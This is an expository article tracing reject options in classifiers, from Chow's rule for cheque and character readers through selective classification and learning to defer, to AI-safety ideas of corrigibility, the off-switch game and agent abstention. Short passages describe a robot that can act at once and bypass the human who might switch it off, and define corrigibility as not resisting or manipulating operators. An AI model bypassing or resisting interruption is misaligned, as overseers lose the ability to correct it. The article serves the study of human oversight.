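# Reject options and AI safety: from character recognition to machines that know when to ask

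## What it means for a machine to decline a decision

A reject option is an extra output on a machine that sorts things into classes. It lets the machine pass a case on, usually to a person, instead of naming a class. Since the 1950s, engineers have fitted reject options to machines that read cheques and letters. Statisticians have worked out when such a machine should use one. In the 2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety began to propose machines that defer to people, ask them for help or let people switch them off. The two bodies of work look alike, but it is not obvious whether the safety researchers drew on the earlier work, reached the same ideas independently, or developed ideas that are only superficially similar.

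### A smudged digit

Rabinow's patent application of November 1960, *Reading machine output controller responsive to reject signals*, describes what should happen when a machine that reads printed characters cannot identify one. The machine has one output wire per character, and a successful reading changes the voltage on that character's wire. If the machine cannot read a smudged 7, it sends a reject signal instead, which stops the paper feed, blocks the reader's outputs and switches on a typewriter at an operator's station. Fast-moving paper does not stop at once, so a display shows the operator where the reader failed and a few characters on each side. The operator looks at the sheet, types a 7 and flips a switch that restarts the machine. The typed 7 goes where the machine's answer would have gone. Rabinow wrote that the reason a machine fails on a given character was "inconsequential"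 to his invention. By then, theorists had begun to ask when a machine should reject a character and when it should risk an answer.

A machine of this sort is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here the ten digits. Many classifiers do this using posterior probabilities, the probability of each class given the observed input. For the smudge, these might be 0.55 for a 7, 0.40 for a 1 and 0.05 for all the other digits together. A machine that has to answer will choose 7, with a 45 per cent chance of error. Rejecting the digit would at least flag the problem, whereas a wrong digit goes into the account unnoticed.

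Rejecting a case also incurs a loss, since somebody must pay the clerk who handles it. The reject cost is this loss as a fraction of the loss from an error. If having a clerk read a digit costs a tenth as much as getting it wrong, the reject cost is 0.1. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, has the machine reject whenever its highest posterior probability falls below one minus the reject cost, which is 0.9 in this example.

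Machines were rejecting characters before Chow framed the task as a statistical decision in which an error is penalized more than a refusal, and a refusal more than a correct answer. *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions* (Griffin, King and Tunis, 1963) describes ERMA, an early reader of magnetic-ink symbols, which scored the signal from each symbol against fourteen stored patterns. It named the best match only if every other score stayed below a fixed fraction of the winning one. Otherwise it reported that identification was not possible. The method did not use probabilities, and lowering the fraction reduced errors but increased rejections.

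A machine's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. A digit reader that rejects 20 of every thousand digits has a coverage of 98 per cent. An error rate means little without the coverage, because a classifier can make almost no errors by rejecting nearly every case.

All this depends on the probabilities being calibrated, which means that the machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the digits it labels with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. If a machine reports 0.99 but is right only four times in five, a threshold of 0.9 will not catch its errors. Calibration also holds only for the kind of data it was checked on. If a bank changes its printers, the machine faces distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it meets in use, and the old threshold may no longer give the old error rate.

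In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for rejecting an input. Ambiguity rejection applies when known classes fit the input about equally well, as with a smudge that could be a 7 or a 1. Novelty rejection is for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, such as a coffee stain. Posterior probabilities are a poor guide to novelty because they must sum to one across the known classes, so a classifier can give the stain a high probability of being an 8.

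### Four acts under similar names

Rabinow's machine declines to classify and gives the job to a clerk in a single step, so it is easy to miss that these are separate acts. The difference is easier to see with agents, which are programs built on large language models that plan a task and carry it out with software tools.

| Act | Who starts it | Who settles the case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to classify | The machine | Nobody yet | A reader returns no digit |
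| Asking a question | The machine | The machine, once it has the answer | A payroll agent asks which employee the user means |
| Handing over the decision | Usually the machine | The person, or another system | A clerk types the digit |
| Letting someone interrupt | The person | The person | An operator presses an off switch and the machine does not resist |

A machine that declines a decision leaves the case open. The teaching slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* define the reject option as refusing to assign a pattern to any class, "possibly" followed by a further look by another system or a human supervisor. This handover is optional and can come much later. In another cheque-reading patent, *Document reject reentry*, the machine stores a marker in memory for each digit it fails to read, and an operator later calls up the record and keys in the missing digits. Abstention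 is the general term for declining to answer or act, whatever happens to the case next.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes asking for clarification from deferring on the grounds that an agent that asks keeps control of the task. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The agent does not know which Sarah, how much or why, and a good question would be about exactly those details. Learning theorists have a strict version of the problem, KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, in which a learner must be accurate whenever it answers and may say "don't know" only a limited number of times.

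Some questions hand the decision to the person being asked. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also want an agent to pause before a binding commitment that the user has not clearly approved, even if the agent has every fact it needs. When it asks "Shall I send the payment?", the user makes the decision. Much the same happens when a learner consults a mentor, a supervisor it can ask what to do in its present situation.

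The term "defer" can mislead because it is used in two senses. In machine learning, learning to defer means training a model to hand a case over when a particular expert is likely to do better. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "deference" to mean leaving certain decisions to people, possibly even when the system believes that it knows better. They compare this to a doctor who is sure that a bedridden patient should have an anaesthetic and expects the patient to say no, but has to ask anyway. A model trained to defer in the machine-learning sense would keep the case if it were that sure of doing better than the expert.

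A person initiates an interruption, and the machine's role is to accept it. AI safety researchers use the word corrigibility for an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating its operators. But the machine may first get to decide whether the person can interrupt. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. The human can interrupt only if the robot waits. Rabinow's reader had no such choice, since nothing in its circuits could stop a clerk from unplugging it. Interruption may also require the machine to hand over control. Critch and Krueger treat shutdown as a special case of handoff, because a system that is flying an aircraft has to give the controls to somebody.

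Studies of agents often put several of these acts under one name. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts refusing, asking for clarification and otherwise withholding a critical action as abstention. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's "informed abstention" leads to a question, a limited check or a handoff, depending on what is missing. Grouping the acts this way is sensible for a designer who mainly wants the agent to stop before it does damage, but it makes an agent's abstention score hard to compare with a cheque reader's reject rate, which counts only one act.

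### A timeline

- 1957: Chow publishes the decision theory of character recognition, which VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, lists as the first introduction of rejection into classification.
- 1970: Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, relates a system's error rate to its reject rate, the relation that an error-reject curve plots.
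- 1993: Dubuisson and Masson write of "distance rejection", another name for novelty rejection, as Hendrickx and colleagues record.
- 1999: Horvitz describes mixed-initiative software, which by the account in *Never the Number* (2026) acts when confident and defers to the user when uncertain.
- 2002: Scerri and colleagues publish a model of "transfer of control" between a meeting-planning system and several people, which Critch and Krueger later cite.
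- 2010: El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse selective classification, the study of classifiers that keep error below a bound on the cases they accept.
- 2015: Soares and colleagues define corrigibility.
- 2016: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues publish the off-switch game.
- 2018: Madras and colleagues introduce learning to defer.
- 2023: Ren and colleagues present KnowNo, a robot planner that requests help when too many plausible plans remain.
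- 2026: Tests of agents multiply, among them *AgentAbstain* and Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, on when coding agents should ask a person.

Research on rejection had been in print for almost sixty years when corrigibility was defined. But learning to defer, which addresses the narrower question of when to hand a case to a fallible human, appeared two years after the off-switch game, so machine learning could have borrowed from AI safety on that question.

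### Three possible histories

The simplest history is that AI safety researchers read the earlier work, or read somebody who had, and built on it. If so, their formulas should match the old ones even in details that could easily have been different, such as expressing the penalty for a handover as a fraction of the penalty for an error. We would expect them to explain any departures from the old formulas. They should also use words like "reject" and "coverage", and their references should lead back to Chow, either directly or through an intermediate paper or two.

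If later researchers rediscovered the reject option independently, their formulas should match the earlier ones after a change of symbols, since anyone who weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of a consultation may reach the same solution. Their terms would come from their own field, and neither group would cite the other until somebody noticed the match. The same pattern could also appear if both groups drew on decision theory without having heard of each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their main result to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value, and Lin and colleagues connect an agent's clarifying questions to the same part of decision theory.

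If the likeness is superficial, reject options and AI safety work share a procedure (act when sure, otherwise consult) but not the mathematics. Relabelling the terms would not turn one formula into the other, because they address different questions. A character reader is unsure which digit is on the paper, whereas the robot in the off-switch game is unsure what the human wants. Timing could also be a real difference. A character reader can reject one digit without affecting the next, but an agent whose user wants a flight cancelled and a window seat on the next departure, an example from Liu and colleagues, has to find out whether the seat exists before it cancels anything. If the two ideas are this different, shared words would prove little, as "defer" already shows, and the missing citations would need no explanation.

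The reject option's influence on AI safety may well differ from one act of declining to another, and it has probably changed over time. By 2026 some authors acknowledge it. Lin and colleagues call the reject option and learning to defer the formal foundations of abstention in agents, and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which presents a system that chooses between executing, asking and refusing, names the classical reject option as an antecedent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider selective prediction the right starting point but think that it does not transfer directly to agents. The influence is less certain in the earlier period, when corrigibility and the off-switch game took shape.

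### What the evidence can settle

The best way to test whether two rules are only superficially alike is to try to derive one from the other mathematically. If the derivation works under stated assumptions, the likeness is real under those assumptions, and the result does not depend on anyone's memory. However, a derivation cannot show who had read whose work, or whether the clerk or doctor who receives the rejected case is as accurate or as available as assumed in the model.

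Reject rates and staffing figures from working systems show what happened to the cases that machines declined to decide, at least where operators counted them. A patent is weaker evidence. Rabinow's shows that somebody had designed the handover by 1960, but not whether any office ever used it. Such records are also only partly relevant to AI safety. A clerk can usually find the right answer on the sheet, whereas a person supervising an AI agent may have to judge a plan without any document that shows whether it is good.

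Clinical studies come closer to that situation, since the doctor who gets a referred case can be wrong too. A study that replays old scans can estimate what a referral rule would have done, but it cannot show how doctors read once they know a machine has already removed the easy cases.

Experiments on current models show whether an agent stops or asks in tasks where the experimenter knows that it should. These experiments often simulate the person the agent can ask. In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, the "human" is a language model that returns a stored answer if the question is about one of the gaps planted in the task, and a fixed, uninformative reply if it is not. This makes the scoring repeatable, but the simulated colleague is always available and never mistaken. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of planning tasks such as scheduling drivers, partly addresses this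 problem by calibrating its simulated operator on the replies of real participants. Results from such experiments also become outdated within months as new models come out, and they are not evidence about the history of the idea, because an agent may fail to ask even if its designers know Chow's work well.

Reference lists are the most direct evidence available for this history, but they measure acknowledgement, which is not quite the same as influence. People pick up ideas from lectures and textbooks that they never cite, and they add citations to finished work, sometimes because a reviewer asked. When *SAFETY SENTRY* names an antecedent, its authors may have started from the reject option or noticed the resemblance while writing up. Research on how scientists cite can at least provide a baseline. If authors in most fields seldom cite decades-old work from a neighbouring field, a paper on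 corrigibility that omits Chow needs no special explanation. However, such research describes averages and cannot explain why a particular author left out a particular paper.

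## The mathematics of rejection: Chow's rule and what followed it in statistics

### From expected loss to a threshold

Suppose a classifier has read a character and computed a posterior probability for each of k classes. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and rejecting the character has a loss of d, the reject cost, whatever its true class. If the classifier names class i, whose posterior is pᵢ, it will be wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ, so its expected loss is also 1 − pᵢ. The best answer is therefore the class with the highest posterior, p, and its expected loss is 1 − p. Rejection has a smaller loss when d < 1 − p, so Chow's rule is to reject the character when p < 1 − d.

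Suppose a misread character costs an office 10 cents and manual keying costs 1 cent, so that d is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. Three characters arrive with top posteriors of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.70. If the machine answers, its errors will cost an average of 0.3 cents for the first character, 0.8 cents for the second and 3 cents for the third. Only the third costs more to answer than to key, so the machine rejects it and answers the others. The expected total is 2.1 cents, compared with 4.1 cents if the machine answered all three and 3 cents if a clerk keyed them all.

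If a misread character cost a dollar instead, d would fall to 0.01 and the same machine should reject all three. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies Chow's rule to systems that escalate tasks outside their competence. It concludes that the threshold is a price and that designers should be able to change it as the stakes change.

Rejection is never worthwhile when its penalty d exceeds 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of classes. The posteriors add up to one, so the highest is at least 1/k, and the best answer is wrong with a probability of at most 1 − 1/k. The limit is 0.9 for ten digits, because even a blind guess is right one time in ten, and one half for two classes.

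Chow began with a more general case in his 1957 paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). He gave a separate weight to every combination of true character and decision, since misreading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a 9. His optimal machine computes a weighted sum for each possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the smallest sum. If all errors have the same weight, and likewise all rejects and all correct readings, the comparison reduces to a single threshold. The reject cost is then the extra loss from a reject divided by the extra loss from an error, both measured against a correct reading.

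Chow also proved that no other rule with the same reject rate makes fewer errors. A different rule that rejects the same share of characters must accept some that Chow's rule rejects, and reject an equal share that Chow's rule accepts. The extra characters it accepts have top posteriors below the threshold, and the extra ones it rejects have top posteriors at or above it, so the exchange cannot reduce the number of errors.

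All of this assumes that the designer knows how often each character occurs and how printing defects and electrical noise distort it. Chow admitted that realistic noise statistics were hard to obtain and that an optimal machine might cost too much to build. He thought a practical alternative was to design clearer characters and control the printing.

### How many rejects it takes to remove an error

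Chow's 1970 paper asks what happens when somebody moves the threshold. Let E be the share of all characters that the machine misreads and R the share that it rejects, and let the machine reject whenever its probability of error, 1 − p, exceeds t. Now lower t by a small amount Δt. The machine rejects a further share ΔR of the characters, and each of these has an error probability between t − Δt and t. If the machine had answered them, it would have misread a share somewhere between (t − Δt)ΔR and tΔR. So E falls by an amount between those two limits. As Δt shrinks to zero the limits meet, which gives

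dE/dR = −t.

At a threshold of 0.1, the machine has to reject ten more characters to remove one more error, and it would have read the other nine correctly. At 0.01, it has to reject a hundred. The error-reject curve therefore falls most steeply at the start, where its slope is no steeper than −(1 − 1/k), and flattens as rejects increase. Engineers already knew from experience that the last few errors took the most rejects to remove. Chow also noted that E cannot exceed t, since every accepted character has an error probability of at most t.

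The relation has a less obvious use. Adding up the small changes from a threshold of zero to a threshold of t gives

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s).

The right-hand side contains only the reject rate at each threshold, so an operator can estimate the error rate without finding any errors. Suppose a machine reads 1,000 digits and rejects 20 of them at a threshold of 0.1. The operator reruns the same digits at lower thresholds and counts 30 rejects at 0.05, 70 at 0.01 and 170 at 0.001. Of the 980 digits the machine accepted at 0.1, 10 must have error probabilities between 0.05 and 0.1, 40 between 0.01 and 0.05, 100 between 0.001 and 0.01, and the other 830 at most 0.001. The expected number of errors among the 980 is therefore between 1 and about 5, and using more thresholds would narrow the range. Chow wanted such a method because a machine records its own rejects, but somebody has to inspect the characters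 to find its errors, and a serious test uses a great many characters.

The estimate is only as accurate as the posteriors used to calculate it. If the machine is overconfident, the integral will give an error rate that is too low, and nobody will notice. Chow proposed a check that does need labelled characters, which is to measure the error-reject curve directly and compare it with the one calculated from the assumed distributions. A mismatch shows that the assumptions are wrong.

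In the same year, Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) restated Chow's rule and added a limit on R, the fraction of cases a machine will reject. Each rejected case has an error probability above the threshold d, so a machine forced to answer the rejected cases would get more than a fraction dR of all cases wrong. R is therefore at most the forced error rate divided by d. For example, a machine that would misread 1 per cent of characters if it had to answer every time will reject at most 10 per cent of them when d is 0.1.

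Hellman and Raviv cited Chow and had worked at the same IBM research centre, but they defined the threshold differently. They put it on the probability of being right, so their t is Chow's 1 − t. They also mention that communication engineers call rejections "erasures". A later paper with different symbols and no mention of "reject" could therefore still descend from Chow's. Matching details are some evidence of borrowing, but a lack of them is only weak evidence that none took place.

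### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule requires the true posteriors, but a working classifier has only estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, illustrate the problem with two overlapping classes. Suppose that, in the region of overlap, the classifier overestimates the posterior of class 1 and underestimates that of class 2. It then accepts some inputs as class 1 that it should reject, and rejects some that it could safely have assigned to class 2. A higher threshold would prevent the false acceptances but cause more needless rejections, and a lower one would do the opposite. No single threshold recovers the reject region that the true posteriors would give, but two can in this example: a higher one for inputs the classifier would assign to class 1 and a lower one for inputs it would assign to class 2.

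Fumera and colleagues' general result is that, at any reject rate, some set of class-specific thresholds makes the accepted cases at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold does. This follows because a single threshold is just the case where all the class thresholds are equal. The result's practical value depends on whether anyone can find better thresholds from limited data. Fumera and colleagues used a step-by-step search that starts with thresholds so low that the classifier rejects nothing. At each step, it tries raising each threshold and keeps the change that adds the most accuracy per additional reject. It stops when no change helps or when the reject rate reaches a ceiling set by the user. The search may miss the best combination of thresholds.

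They tested it on satellite-style optical and radar data from farmland near Feltwell in England, with 10,944 pixels showing sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. They trained two classifiers, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network, on 5,124 of the pixels. On the remaining 5,820, class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at reject rates up to 20 per cent. But they also used the same 5,820 pixels to choose the thresholds. Five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a data set more closely than Chow's single threshold can, so some of the advantage might disappear on new pixels.

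Class-specific thresholds also correct only the errors in the probabilities that depend on the predicted class. If a digit reader is overconfident about faint 7s and underconfident about bold ones, a single threshold for 7s is again a compromise. The alternative is to calibrate the probabilities and then apply Chow's rule unchanged, as some builders of AI agents now do.

### Inputs that belong to no class

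Even with perfect posteriors, Chow's rule can accept a coffee stain as a digit, because of the division in Bayes' formula. The posterior of a class is its frequency times the likelihood of the input under that class, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. Suppose the ten digits are equally common, and the stain has a likelihood of one in a billion under the model for 8 and one in a trillion under each of the other nine. These likelihoods are so low that no digit would plausibly produce the mark. But the likelihood under 8 is a thousand times higher than under any other digit, so the posterior of 8 is about 0.99, and Chow's rule accepts the stain as an 8.

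A novelty test can use the sum that Bayes' rule divides by, which measures how likely the input is across all the classes. If that sum is very small, the machine rejects the input, even if one class is much more probable than the others. Dubuisson and Masson's distance rejection is also a novelty test.

The two kinds of rejection also have different causes. Ambiguity arises where the classes overlap or the model is too simple to follow the boundary between them, and Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more training data will fix neither problem. Novel inputs come from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, gradual changes in the world, or people trying to fool the classifier. A novelty test only has to compare an input with the training data, so it can filter inputs before they reach any classifier, whereas a test for ambiguity needs the classifier's output.

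Expected loss determines the threshold for rejecting ambiguous inputs, but not the floor for a novelty test. To calculate the expected loss from accepting a strange input, a designer would need the probability that it belongs to no known class, and the training data contain no examples from which to estimate that probability. The designer therefore has to choose the floor by judgement or find examples of strange inputs elsewhere.

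### Learning a rejector from examples

In the 2000s, statisticians began to ask what a learner could guarantee with only a finite sample and no knowledge of the distributions. The simplest approach is a plug-in rule, which estimates the posteriors from data and puts the estimates into Chow's formula. Jiang (2026) recounts in *Answer or Abstain* that Herbei and Wegkamp analysed such rules in 2006 for noisy labels, where the same input can have different classes.

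With two classes, let η be the probability of class 1. The optimal rule names class 1 if η is above 1 − d, names class 2 if η is below d, and rejects anything in between. An error in estimating η changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across one of these thresholds. With d at 0.1, a learner that estimates 0.97 when the truth is 0.99 still decides correctly, but one that estimates 0.91 when the truth is 0.89 wrongly names class 1 instead of rejecting. Learning should therefore be fast if η is close to a threshold for few inputs.

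Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, took the more direct approach of looking for the classifier with the lowest total loss on the sample. This is hard to compute because the loss takes only the values 0, d and 1. A small change to the classifier usually leaves the total unchanged, but the total jumps when an example crosses a boundary, so a computer has no slope to follow. They replaced the stepped loss with a convex surrogate loss, a bowl-shaped function whose average over the sample a computer can minimise efficiently. They proved that minimising the expected surrogate loss also minimises the expected original loss, and that the fast rates appear when η is unlikely to be near the critical values.

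Both approaches use one function to classify and to reject. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes and colleagues (2016) instead trained a classifier and a separate rejector together. This can help when the classifier is too simple for its task. Suppose inputs lie on a line from 0 to 10, with class A below 5 and class B above 5, except for a pocket of A between 8 and 9. A classifier that can make only one cut should make it at 5. If its confidence grows with distance from the cut, it will be more confident inside the pocket, where it is always wrong, than at 6, where it is always right. No threshold on its confidence will isolate the pocket, but a separate rejector could learn to reject everything between 8 and 9. *Removable Defects* applies the same reasoning to systems that escalate, concluding that if the part that acts is limited, the part that detects trouble has to be a separate function.

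An option to reject can also make learning easier. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a single input whose label is nearly a coin toss. A learner that has to answer may need very many examples to find out which label is slightly more common. If the penalty for abstaining is a little less than half the penalty for an error, abstaining on this input is about as good as either answer. The learner then only has to establish that the label is close to a coin toss, which takes far fewer examples.

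### Setting a limit on errors instead of a price

Chow's rule requires somebody to say how bad a rejection is relative to an error, and often nobody can. It is hard, for example, to weigh a letter sent to the wrong town against a minute of a clerk's time. Selective classification avoids this comparison by setting a limit on the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted cases, or E/(1 − R) in Chow's symbols. The machine then accepts as many cases as it can without exceeding that limit.

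A learner can avoid errors altogether in the noise-free case, where some rule available to it labels every input correctly. It does so by answering only when all the available rules that fit the examples give the same label. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 algorithm as dealing with this case. Chow had described a similar machine in 1957, an "error-free system" that accepts a signal if only one character could have produced it and rejects everything else. Chow's system required knowing in advance every distortion that each character could suffer, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner works from examples.

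When some errors are acceptable, Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts from a trained classifier and any score that ranks its answers by confidence. The user chooses a target error rate and an acceptable chance that the guarantee will fail. The algorithm tries a threshold on the score, counts the errors among the accepted examples in a labelled sample, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for sampling error. It repeats these steps in a binary search over thresholds, then returns the classifier with its threshold and error bound.

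Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure needs labelled cases, which Chow's error estimate did not, but it doesn't need Chow's accurate probabilities, because its confidence score does not have to be a probability. An overconfident network can still be used safely, and a score that ranks cases badly only lowers coverage. But the labelled sample has to come from the same source as the cases the machine will handle, so a bank that changes its printers loses the guarantee. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gets error guarantees from conformal prediction, which also uses held-out data to set its limits. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it still needs the new cases to resemble the held-out ones.

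Franc and colleagues proved that these methods have the same optimal solution as Chow's theory, though they look like an alternative to it. They compared three problems: minimising expected loss at a given reject cost, maximising coverage with a limit on errors, and minimising errors with a minimum coverage. In each, the optimal classifier predicts the class with the lowest expected loss and rejects when that loss exceeds a threshold. The problems differ only in how the threshold is chosen.

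The last two problems may also need a coin toss, as one of Chow's examples shows. Two classes are equally common. Measurements of class 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of class 2 between 0.5 and 2.5. A measurement between 0.5 and 1 could come from either class, and naming class 1 is wrong one time in three. Three-eighths of all cases fall in this zone. The machine can accept them all, for an error rate of one-eighth and no rejects, or reject them all, for no errors and a reject rate of three-eighths. A threshold cannot produce anything in between because every case in the zone has the same error probability. If the machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether to accept each of these cases, it rejects three-sixteenths of all cases and misreads one-sixteenth. Franc and colleagues give the general formula for how often the machine should accept such borderline cases.

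A paper that sets an error limit without mentioning a reject cost may still be describing Chow's rule. This equivalence assumes that the designer knows the distributions. With limited data, the methods need different information and can fail in different ways.

### Deferring to an expert who can be wrong

So far, the loss from a rejection has been a fixed number. It covers the clerk's time and can also cover the clerk's mistakes, if they occur at a steady rate. In the office where an error costs 10 cents, a clerk who misreads one character in fifty adds 0.2 cents to the 1-cent keying charge. A rejection then costs 1.2 cents, which raises the reject cost to 0.12 and lowers the threshold to 0.88 without changing the form of the rule.

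That changes if the clerk finds some characters harder to read than others. Suppose the character with a top posterior of 0.70 is badly faded, and the clerk misreads 40 per cent of faded characters. Handing it over costs an expected 5 cents, 1 for keying and 4 for errors, compared with 3 cents if the machine answers. The machine should answer, although Chow's rule with a fixed reject cost would send the character to the clerk.

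The general condition follows from the same comparison of losses. Let q(x) be the probability that the expert is right about input x, and c(x) the cost of consulting the expert, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the machine answers, the expected loss is 1 − p(x). If it defers, the expected loss is 1 − q(x) + c(x). The machine should therefore defer when

p(x) < q(x) − c(x).

When consultation is free, this means deferring whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the machine. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves the rule for that case, with ties going to the expert.

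If the expert's expected loss, 1 − q + c, is the same constant d for every input, the condition becomes p(x) < 1 − d, which is Chow's rule. The simplest case is an expert who never errs, since d is then just the consultation cost. The rule does not follow for a clerk who is right 98 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time on faded characters, because the clerk's expected loss varies with the input.

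Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, whose final version appeared in 2018, had already proved this reduction in terms of training objectives. The objective for learning to reject adds a fixed penalty for every pass, while the objective for learning to defer adds whatever loss the human decision-maker incurs on that example. If the human's loss is the same on every example, adjusting the penalty makes the two objectives identical. They therefore described rejection learning as a special case of learning to defer. They argued that the general case is more realistic because somebody usually has to decide after the model passes. If a judge is biased against some group of defendants, or often wrong about them, the model should decide more of those cases itself, even when it is unsure.

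Madras and colleagues cite Chow's two papers and also work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on machines that pursue common goals with humans, which they describe as part of "the AI safety literature". So at least one group of machine-learning researchers knew of both lines of work by 2017. The evidence for their method was more limited than their theorem. Because data on real decisions were hard to get, they simulated decision-makers who were accurate, heavily biased or inconsistent. Their deferring models improved accuracy or fairness with each.

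The expert may have information the machine lacks, such as what is written elsewhere on the sheet. This doesn't change the condition, but it makes q(x) hard to learn, because the machine has to predict from its own input when that information will help.

One way to apply the rule is to train a classifier, separately estimate how often the expert is right on each kind of input, and compare the expert's accuracy with the classifier's. This is optimal with unlimited data and no limit on the complexity of the models. Mozannar and Sontag constructed a case where it fails with simple models. The data contain a majority group, whose classes the expert identifies perfectly but no straight line can separate, and a minority group, whose classes a straight line separates well. A linear classifier trained on both groups has to compromise and probably separates the classes in neither. If the classifier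 and the rejector are trained together, the rejector can send the majority to the expert, and the classifier only has to fit the minority. What a simple classifier should learn therefore depends on who will receive the rejected cases.

Training the two together is difficult because the loss moves in jumps, a problem Bartlett and Wegkamp had also faced. Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as one more class. Their training loss always rewards probability placed on the correct label, and it also rewards probability placed on "defer" for examples where the expert was right. The best possible model gives each label a score of ηᵢ/(1 + q) and deferral a score of q/(1 + q), where ηᵢ is the true posterior of label i and q is the probability that the expert is right. Since the scores share a denominator, the model defers exactly when q is at least as large as the highest posterior. Training on this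 loss therefore leads to the optimal rule if data and model are unlimited, a property called consistency. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent.

Consistency guarantees less in practice because real models are limited. Later researchers wanted a further guarantee that if some combination of classifier and rejector within the limited class makes no errors, training will find it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that a broad family of losses built on Mozannar and Sontag's lacks this guarantee even with one expert. The paper covers systems that choose among several experts, where the underlying rule is still to send each case to whichever of the model and the experts has the lowest expected loss. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) is for models that are already trained. One of its deferral rules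 puts a threshold on the ratio between two probability densities, and the paper proves that this is Chow's rule with a rescaled threshold. A second version gives Chow's rule for a distribution reweighted by the expert's performance.

### Chow's rule as a scoring system for language models

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, a language model does best by guessing whenever it does not know. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026 that tests should state a confidence threshold t and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 10 less. Dividing these differences by 10 gives losses of 0.1 and 1, the reject cost and the error cost in the example of the 10-cent mistake. Jiang notes that this is Chow's scheme with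 a reject cost of 1 − t.

Chow assumed the posteriors were known. Jiang asks how many examples a learner needs before it can score well on such a test, and how much being allowed to abstain helps it. His theorems cover noise-free questions with two possible answers, so all the learner's doubt comes from having seen too few examples. When the threshold t is one half or less, abstaining brings no gain, as with Chow's rule for two classes. Above one half, it can reduce the expected loss by a factor of at most 1/(2(1 − t)), which is 5 when t is 0.9.

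How much of that factor a learner gets depends on what it is trying to learn. Suppose the answer is "no" below some unknown point on a line and "yes" above it. After some examples, the learner knows the point lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Inside that gap either answer may be wrong about half the time, so abstaining there reduces the loss a lot, and Jiang finds a gain proportional to 1/(1 − t). Now suppose the answer is "yes" only within an unknown interval. A learner that has seen only "no" cannot rule out a short "yes" interval in any of the gaps between its examples, but for any one gap "no" is very probably right. Abstaining in all of them would add about as much loss as the occasional error, and with enough examples the gain is no more than a constant factor, however severe the penalty for errors.

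The reject option is most useful when a learner can narrow its uncertainty to a few cases. If a rare error could occur in almost any case, even a calibrated learner must either abstain on nearly all of them or accept the risk.

Chow's rule is also used in designing AI agents. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that turn questions about clinical data into database queries. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and withholding an answer to an answerable question earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, delivering it earns p − (1 − p)λ points on average, so the system should deliver it when p is at least λ/(1 + λ). The paper credits this threshold to Chow and calibrates p before applying it, because the rule is "only optimal for honest probabilities".

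The same system can also stop the agent partway through a run to save computing time, but the paper gives no formula for deciding when to do so. Stopping a run whose answer the system would have withheld anyway avoids the remaining steps without changing the score. But if the estimate is low halfway through, the system can also stop a run that would have ended in a correct answer. Chow's machine had the whole character as input when it decided, whereas an agent's chance of being right can change with every step.

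## The mathematics of asking: learners that query a teacher or mentor

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Chow assumed that the designer knew the probabilities in advance. A machine that learns while it acts starts without them, and what it learns depends partly on what it does. Theorists of online learning usually score such a machine by its regret, which is the gap between its total reward and what a good comparison policy would have earned. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. They count a learner as successful if its average regret per step shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. By that standard, a driving system that causes 100 fatal crashes in a million decisions does well, because it averages one crash per 10,000 decisions.

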